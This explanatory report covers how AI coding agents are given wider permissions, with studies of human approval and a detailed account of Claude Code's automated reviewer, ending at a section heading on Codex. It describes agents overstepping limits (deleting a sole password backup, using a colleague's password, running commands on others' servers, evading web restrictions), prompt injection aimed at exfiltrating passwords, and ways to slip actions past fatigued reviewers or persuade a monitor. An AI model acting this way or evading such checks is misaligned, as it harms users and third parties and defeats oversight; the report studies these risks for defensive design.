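# Widening the autonomy and action permissions of deployed AI agents

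## What it means for an AI agent to act without asking

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, not only by answering in text. Each action it requests, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button, is a tool call. A permission is a rule about what the agent may do and whether it must ask a person first. The first widely used agents often asked for approval. Since then, their makers and users have been removing approval steps, granting write access (the ability to change or delete data, not only read it), and letting agents spend money. Robotaxi companies do something similar when they remove the safety driver, a trained person in the car who can take over.

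### One bug fix, four arrangements

Suppose a developer at an online shop has to fix a bug that applies a discount code twice, then publish the fix. The developer finds the faulty lines, changes them, runs the shop's tests, pushes the change to the repository (the shared store of the project's code and its history) and deploys it. Deploying puts the new version on the servers that customers use, and the change doesn't affect customers until then.

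In the oldest arrangement, the model only suggests text. A developer describes a bug, gets back a few lines of code, pastes them in and does the rest by hand. A bad suggestion can still reach customers, but only if a person puts it into the product.

A model with tools can do the steps itself, stopping before each one for an approval prompt, a request that holds the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way in Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. So the agent reads the shop's code without asking, but asks before the edit, the test run, the push and the deploy. The weakness is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts,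 according to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The third arrangement replaces the person with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions. Claude Code calls this auto mode. Edits inside the project folder go through without review, and the reviewer checks most other actions. By default, it lets the agent push to the repository it is working in, but blocks production deploys and merges of pull requests (proposals to add a change to the main code) that no human has approved. The agent can therefore write, test and push the discount fix without asking anyone, but can't deploy it to customers. However, many companies set their servers to deploy whatever lands on the repository's default branch, its main line of code, and Anthropic's default rules allow pushes to that branch too. At those companies, pushing the fix to the default branch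 also releases it, and whether a person sees it first depends on how the company has protected the branch.

Last, an agent can run with almost no checks on its actions. Claude Code has a setting for this, whose name begins with "dangerously", that leaves only a handful of safeguards, such as a prompt before a command that would wipe the home directory. The agent edits, tests, pushes and deploys code without asking, and the developer may come back to a finished job or an outage. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this setting, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

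### Reach, approver and limits

Giving an agent more autonomy can mean changing any of three things: which files, network addresses, accounts and commands it can access; whether a person, a model or nobody approves its actions; and how long it may run, or how much it may do or spend, before anyone checks on it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings for its coding agent, Codex, that can be changed independently. The sandbox mode limits what the agent can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. With the policy set to "never ask", Codex can run in a read-only sandbox, where it can work out why the discount applies twice but can't change anything. In a sandbox that allows writing to the project folder, it can also rewrite the code. With no sandbox, it can also deploy the code if the developer's machine holds the keys to the servers.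 Nobody approves the agent's actions in any of these cases, but each step increases the blast radius, meaning how much a mistaken action could damage and whose property it could affect.

An agent's approver can change while its reach stays the same. In Auto-review mode, Codex keeps the same sandbox as in its standard mode, with the same folder and the same closed network, but approval requests go to a reviewing model instead of the user.

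Limits on how long an agent works unchecked can change even when its sandbox and approval prompts stay the same. Suppose two developers run the same agent in the same sandbox with no prompts, but one checks on it every five minutes and the other goes home. If the agent misreads the discount rules at minute three, the first developer loses a few minutes of work, while the second returns to a night's work built on the error. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users trusting the tool with bigger jobs, not only from better models. Running time is a rough measure, since a faster model does the same work in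 fewer minutes.

The three settings are separate, but changing one can change the effect of another. Codex's reviewer checks only requests that would leave the sandbox, and actions inside it go ahead unreviewed. An operator who opens the network therefore also removes every prompt that network access used to trigger, without changing the approval policy. If an agent can do very little, such as only call a calculator, it may be acceptable to run it without an approver.

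### Scales of autonomy

People have been trying to put levels on this since long before language models. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying how operators on the surface should control robots under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

1. The person does the whole job and hands it to the computer only to execute.
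2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and does it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the job and then reports what it did.
8. The computer does the job and reports only if the person asks.
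9. The computer does the job and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

An approval prompt is level 5, and an agent that deploys unchecked and leaves a log is around level 7. Discussions of agents tend to skip level 6, the chance to veto, but it is a real option for actions that can wait a few minutes. The list covers only a person and a computer, so it has no level for a second computer that approves the first one's actions. It also doesn't account for how much an action affects, so deleting a scratch file and deploying to live servers are both level 5 if a person approves them first. One task can involve several levels. For example, Claude Code in Manual mode reads files without asking but edits them only on approval. Later work by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed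 part of this by giving separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

The best-known scale today comes from cars. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full (5). At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person must take over when it prompts them. At level 4 it needs no person to take over, as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for, and at level 5 it has no such limits.

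SAE International defines its levels of driving automation by the role each party is designed to have, which may differ from what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control runs still counts as the driver. A level therefore doesn't measure how well a car drives or whether the person in it is paying attention. It also doesn't show how widely a feature can operate, because the standard treats the places and conditions it can handle, its operational design domain, as a separate matter. Level 4 covers both a shuttle on one campus loop and a robotaxi working a whole city. A level 4 robotaxi tested with a safety driver on board is still level 4 after the safety driver gets out, even though that is the riskiest step in the programme.

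For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built five levels around the role left to the user. They illustrate them with one agent, one set of tools and one request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI:

| Level | The user's role | What happens with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries |
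| 2 | Collaborator | They split the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only for logins, blockers or sign-off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be made to consult its user at every turn, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. That is right, so a new model's ability only partly settles whether it is "ready" for more freedom. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels for sorting companies' internal agents by risk. Level names need care when comparing scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts scales by whether they rate the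 agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. In one that rates the agent's role, "AI as a consultant" is a low level where the AI speaks only when called.

Feng and colleagues deliberately leave an agent's reach out of their levels, calling it agency and treating it separately. But they propose that a certificate of an agent's level should lapse when the agent gets a new tool or moves to a new environment, which implies that reach and level affect each other. Their level 4 also covers both approvers who read each request and those who approve without reading, a problem they list as an open question. Automated reviewers fit the scale badly too, because it describes only the user. For a decision about a particular deployment, stating what the agent can reach, who approves its actions and what limits apply is more informative than any single level.

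### Four reasons an agent may do harm

Why would an agent working on a discount bug do any damage? Anthropic's March 2026 post names four possible reasons.

The first is the overeager action, which helps with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, when a deploy fails for lack of a password, the agent might search the machine, find a colleague's password and use it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines such an action as one that lies outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly allows and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. In one of the paper's tests, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the backup.

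Across 500 such scenarios, how often agents overstepped depended heavily on the product around the model. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing by default, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, a 25-fold spread. Qu and colleagues planted a trap in every scenario, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in daily work, and the products differ in more than their permission rules. The prompt's wording also mattered. In paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so 17.1% of the time without that passage.

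In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong, usually about how much its action will affect. For example, it might treat a database the whole company uses as a test copy. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have been someone else's.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or message, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The discount bug, for example, may have arrived as a customer's complaint, and a customer could add a line telling the agent to send the shop's passwords to a certain address "for validation".

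Lastly, the agent may pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment.

Blocking an action works whatever caused it, so the cause matters less for setting permissions than for detection. A tired human or a reviewing model can easily approve an overeager action because it looks like sensible problem-solving, whereas an attacker's request to send passwords to a strange address looks plainly wrong.

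### Why operators widen permissions anyway

People let agents act without asking mostly because they want to get more done. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* argues that you can't start a large task and walk away if you have to approve every file edit and command. The robotics company Nuro runs coding agents overnight and has finished work ready for review in the morning, which would be impossible if someone had to stay up to approve each action. Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. That comparison isn't an experiment, and keen users may be both more likely to turn the mode on and more productive to begin with.

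People tend to let an agent act without asking more often as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's February figures, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving each step with watching the agent and stepping in, which is reasonable as long as someone is actually watching and bad actions can be undone.

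An action that an agent takes without asking can usually be undone. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical example. Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and it could not see whether some of the actions were simulated. Still, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, and a single one can do serious damage. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that in 2026 erased the production database of a company called PocketOS along with its backup. The damage can also fall on people who did not grant the permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude, during tests and in-house work, ran commands on other people's servers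 through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but the owners of those sites had no say in how much freedom the agent got.

The main steps so far, by date:

- **October 2020, robotaxis:** Waymo opens rides with no one at the wheel to the general public in the Phoenix area.
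- **October 2023, robotaxis:** California suspends Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars drags a pedestrian in San Francisco.
- **October 2024, browser and computer use:** Anthropic releases a test version of Claude that works a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.
- **January 2025, browser agents:** OpenAI releases Operator, which hands control back to the user for logins and payment details.
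- **June 2025, robotaxis:** Tesla starts rides in Austin with a safety monitor, a safety driver who sits outside the driver's seat.
- **September 2025, payments:** OpenAI lets ChatGPT users in the US buy goods inside the chat, confirming each purchase themselves.
- **March 2026, coding agents:** Anthropic releases auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview.
- **August 2026, coding agents:** Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans.
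- **October 2026, agents beyond coding:** Anthropic announces the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

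## Measuring how well human approval works before removing it

Removing an approval prompt removes only as much safety as the prompt was providing. If the developer at the online shop reads every request and refuses the bad ones, removing the prompts is a real loss of safety. But if the developer clicks "allow" while answering email, little changes except that the interruptions stop. The baseline for the decision is therefore how people check requests in practice, with their usual workload and habits.

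Operators can overestimate or underestimate how well human approval works. Those who assume reviewers never tire will consider any replacement reckless, while those who assume nobody reads the prompts will consider any replacement harmless. The latter judgment may be wrong for a small team that gets five requests a day, all about live servers.

### How to measure the check

Approval rates are the easiest figure to collect, but on their own they show very little about how carefully people review requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, nearly the same rate as someone who approves everything without looking. In the August 2026 post announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a rate that could occur whether users read the prompts carefully or not at all.

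To measure how well people catch dangerous requests, an operator has to plant some. The operator replaces the text of a real request with a dangerous command, makes sure that approving it runs nothing, and records the answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call such planted errors canaries. The share of dangerous requests that people approve is their miss rate. The operator also needs to measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that people refuse, because a person who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero.

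A precise estimate of the catch rate requires many planted requests. A team that plants 100 and sees people catch 14 knows only that the true rate is between about 9% and 22%. That is still enough to tell a check that mostly fails from one that mostly works, which is often all the team needs to know. Mitchell and colleagues warn that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could reuse for performance reviews, and that staff who know the measure may start working to score well on it.

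Asking people how careful they are is a poor way to measure how well their approval works. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates how careful people believed they were, what they visibly did to check an agent's work, and whether they dealt with a planted defect. These can differ widely. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had turned against them. About three quarters felt confident that they could spot AI risks, but only 8.6% noticed the deception.

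Time per decision is easy to log. A long pause doesn't prove that anyone read the request, but an approval after half a second almost certainly means that nobody did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals hold steady, or that fail to rise when the agent's actions get more complicated. The measurement should exclude time a request spends waiting for a reviewer. In open-source projects, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that the median delay before a person reviewed an agent's pull request grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience. The same reviewers left fewer comments, so the requests were probably sitting in a queue.

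A single average also doesn't show how attention changes. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites older findings that people get worse at noticing things after watching for a long time, and respond less to an alarm after hearing many false ones (the "cry-wolf" effect). An operator should therefore plant some requests early in a session and some late, and compare the results.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

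In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment that existed only for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

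The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 were allowed by both.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
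| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Keeping the person as a second check adds almost nothing here. A system that required both checks to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6% instead of 89.0%, and would still have needed every approval prompt.

People also did worse on the commands the reviewer missed, where their help was most needed. They caught 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the rest. If people and the reviewer had failed independently, people would have caught around 16 of the 116. Presumably some commands looked less alarming than others to both people and the reviewer.

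Refusals also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking one person over a session. If the people who click fastest are also the ones who reach the fiftieth prompt, part of the fall reflects differences between testers. Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five dangerous commands in six, so approval fatigue within a session can't fully explain the low refusal rate.

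There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers, and they don't all point the same way.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have approved commands that they would have questioned on their own laptops. Some may also have guessed, correctly, that nothing in the environment could break. This is the weakness most likely to matter, and it could mean that the true rate for developers at work is well above 13.6%. However, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, which may have had the opposite effect.

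Anthropic sells the winning product and benefits when customers let it run longer. Anthropic also chose the commands, and its post doesn't list them or break down the results by type. A different set of commands might narrow the gap, though it would have to be very different to reverse a score of 800 to 6. An independent repeat would still be useful.

The commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easy for people to recognize, and 13.6% probably makes human approval look better than it is. They should also have been easy for the reviewer, whose job is to block destructive and irreversible actions. Neither result is much evidence about overeager actions that look like sensible tidying, such as the deleted backup in Qu and colleagues' tests. The gap between people and the reviewer could be smaller or larger for those actions.

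Finally, the post gives no false alarm rate for this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% alone isn't enough to conclude that the reviewer is better overall.

Evidence from real projects points in the same direction. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade them for harm. Harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database without the user's explicit request appeared in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

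### How people approve in ordinary work

For many users, the baseline is lower still, because they have already switched off many of the prompts with allow rules, which let matching commands run without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as anything that starts with "python". The two kinds of rule are nearly the same in practice, since a Python script can do whatever a shell command can.

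An operator who measures only the prompts that people see will overestimate how well human approval works, because people can't refuse requests they are never shown. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval checks off, so if dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, a 13.6% catch rate would fall to about 10% overall, before counting any allow rules.

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study looked at customers' own agents as well as the habits of Claude Code users. Among the customers' agents, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Step-by-step approval gets less practical as the number of steps grows, so people check less where mistakes are hardest to see. A model made these classifications without access to any review that customers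 did afterwards.

Surveys of developers help to explain the behaviour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". When asked about permissions in general, 70% said they paid close attention. The contrast with a 13.6% catch rate could be due to a difference in population, the weakness of self-reports as evidence, or quite possibly both.

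In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. An operator therefore can't infer that people who review code carefully are also checking commands. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

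Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers reporting on themselves, and it can't show that awareness causes carelessness. But it gives little reason to expect that teaching people about the risks would fix approval.

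The decline can happen over months as well as within a session. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. The agents may have been getting better, which would make more approvals reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Justified confidence and habit can both lead to more approvals and less effort, and planting errors is one of the few ways to tell them apart.

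### Experiments in which people did better

People's catch rate can be much higher than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the task required. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task needed.

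This set-up made bad actions easier to catch than Anthropic's did, because they made up more than a third of the total, the session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. How often people caught a bad action also varied widely by action. Only 7 of the 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it call the airport, which nobody had asked for. They seem to have judged actions more by whether they minded them than by whether they had requested them. That suggests a human check will be weak against overeager actions that look helpful.

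Better prompts may raise the rate too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only in the history.

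They gave four groups of 20 people different versions of the prompt, with 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
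| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Restating the same facts as a consequence ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") cut unsafe approvals by about 8 more points, but the uncertainty runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so it may have had no effect. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. The better prompts also doubled the time per decision and made people refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

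Both experiments probably overstate how many dangerous requests people would catch at work, where such requests are rare, because people who have just seen several bad requests expect more.

### Dropping the prompt or repairing it

All this could mean either that approving single actions is a weak check that an operator can give up, or that the check is badly designed and should be fixed.

The case for removing human approval is mainly that it is burdensome and catches little. It can also cause approval fatigue, which Anthropic and Perplexity, a maker of AI search and browsing products, both identify as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Prompts can also drive people to something worse than having no prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files. User review played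 a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic also advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action, which it thinks adds friction without necessarily adding safety.

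Those who want to repair human approval reply that it hasn't had a fair test. Most approval prompts in today's products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers have designed agents around the agent's needs rather than the overseer's. They propose grouping related actions into one review, having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers, and choosing reviewers who don't gain when the work is approved.

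They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for which the person has to answer. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, including those given out of fatigue, and the agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. Salerno and colleagues make a similar point about permissions. A tool that learns from past clicks may treat fatigue as a preference and stop asking. An operator who cites a 97% approval rate as proof that users are happy for the agent to go ahead makes the same mistake.

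Reviewing 100 plain prompts at 16 seconds each takes about 27 minutes. At 33 seconds each, the better prompts from Hossain and colleagues' experiment would take 55 minutes, which few developers would tolerate. Repairing approval with better prompts therefore only makes sense if there are far fewer of them, which is possible. For example, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. That would leave 16 prompts out of 100, or about 9 minutes with the better design.

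Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models why asking less could even be safer. An automated guard scores 125 actions and sends the riskier ones to a person. The person is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each request, to a floor of 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's performance reaches its floor at the 65th request, so a reviewer who sees all 125 is nearly useless for roughly the second half. In the model, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through. The best available setting sent 64% of actions and let 42% of dangerous ones through. Sending too few actions lets the guard's own mistakes through, and sending too many wears out the reviewer. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding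 one bad action among harmless filler. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 filler actions were enough to get the bad one approved 40% of the time.

Turan notes that these results describe an assumed reviewer, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. Anthropic's data suggest that the starting point is much too generous, since Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers began by catching about 17%. If that is typical, asking less often would raise the catch rate from 5% to 17% at most. Yan's experiment offers a weak hint of the same limit. One group received 10 prompts instead of 18 because a model had already passed 8 harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the people who saw everything, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

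Approval prompts therefore need to be both fewer and better, but nobody has yet tested the two changes together with dangerous requests as rare as they are in real work. Until someone does, it is reasonable to hope that prompts can be fixed, and some evidence supports this, but the evidence against today's prompts is stronger.

Letting users set standing rules doesn't solve the problem. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions case by case, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action one at a time.

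### Reviewing plans and interrupting

People can also stay involved by approving plans instead of each action. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3% of single permission requests, so they evidently read plans. That fits with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found that in a typical Claude Code session people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan covers the part on which they have opinions. Reviewing a plan also takes less attention than approving each action, since each instruction sets off about ten actions.

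The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because users may reject a plan when they want a different approach, and Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps to see who noticed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the main limit of plan review, which is that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action. In the discount bug example, a developer who reads "fix the calculation, run the tests, deploy" can strike out the deployment. But the plan won't show that the test command uses the live customer database, or that a file the agent opens an hour later contains an attacker's instructions. Plan review is good at catching a misunderstood task, but other problems need a sandbox or a reviewer.

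Experienced Claude Code users already seem to supervise by watching and interrupting. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of practitioners interrupt, redirect or stop agents, but 40% let them run with little active monitoring.

People interrupt agents mostly to keep the work on course. In the February study, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons concerned a dangerous action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

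Watching an agent is also less useful when the agent acts quickly. A person can stop an agent that is spending twenty minutes on the wrong approach, but a deletion takes a second. If an action can't be undone, watching helps only if something makes the agent wait. Agents do sometimes stop on their own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

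In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when reviewing the usual step-by-step display of what an agent had done. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Anyone who improves an approval prompt or a log should therefore test it with planted errors rather than by asking users whether they like it.

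This suggests that the shop could first drop prompts for edits and test runs, provided that the tests can't reach live data. Those actions are frequent and easy to undo, and the developer is probably not reading the prompts. The prompt before deployment is worth keeping because it is rare and can state in one line that the change goes live for every customer. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic, which has published the strongest evidence against approval prompts, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

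## Replacing the human approver with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer answers in seconds and doesn't become less careful after many requests, but it can repeat the same mistake many times. Anthropic and OpenAI each released one for their coding agents in spring 2026. The two designs differ in which actions reach the reviewer and what it reads before deciding.

### How auto mode decides

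Claude Code sorts every tool call into one of three tiers before running it. First-tier calls run immediately. They are actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, and commands the user has allowed by a narrow rule, such as "run the code formatter". Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every command starting with "python", because they would let the most damaging commands skip the reviewer.

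The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder. These also go ahead without review, except for edits to a few protected files. Anthropic reasons that version control lets a person see such edits later and reverse them. Everything else is in the third tier and goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of subagents (helper agents that do part of the job).

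The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer on each action. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking, but most actions pass. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. Reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, but the filter alone would block far too much harmless work. The reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Sonnet 5 by default.

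Both stages apply a written rulebook. At launch it had more than twenty rules for blocking actions, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. The reviewer is supposed to judge a command by what it does, not how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the script. Under Anthropic's current settings, a user can lift most blocks by asking for the exact action, but nothing the user says in the conversation lifts the block on sending sensitive data outside.

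Claude Code shows the reviewer the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's own prose or the results that tools return. If the agent has gone wrong, its prose may contain a persuasive excuse, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", which the reviewer might accept. Removing tool results keeps the reviewer from following instructions that outsiders have put in them, for example on a web page.

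When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer became less accurate on overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and includes the agent's own framing. When it saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Without the results, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March but has since given the reviewer a few of the missing facts. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the reviewer, in wording the agent can't influence.

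When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. If the reviewer gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve actions. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

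Subagents need extra checks because they receive the main agent's instructions as if they were a user's request, so everything in those instructions would seem authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, each action the subagent takes, and the subagent's whole record when it reports back.

### How Codex Auto-review decides

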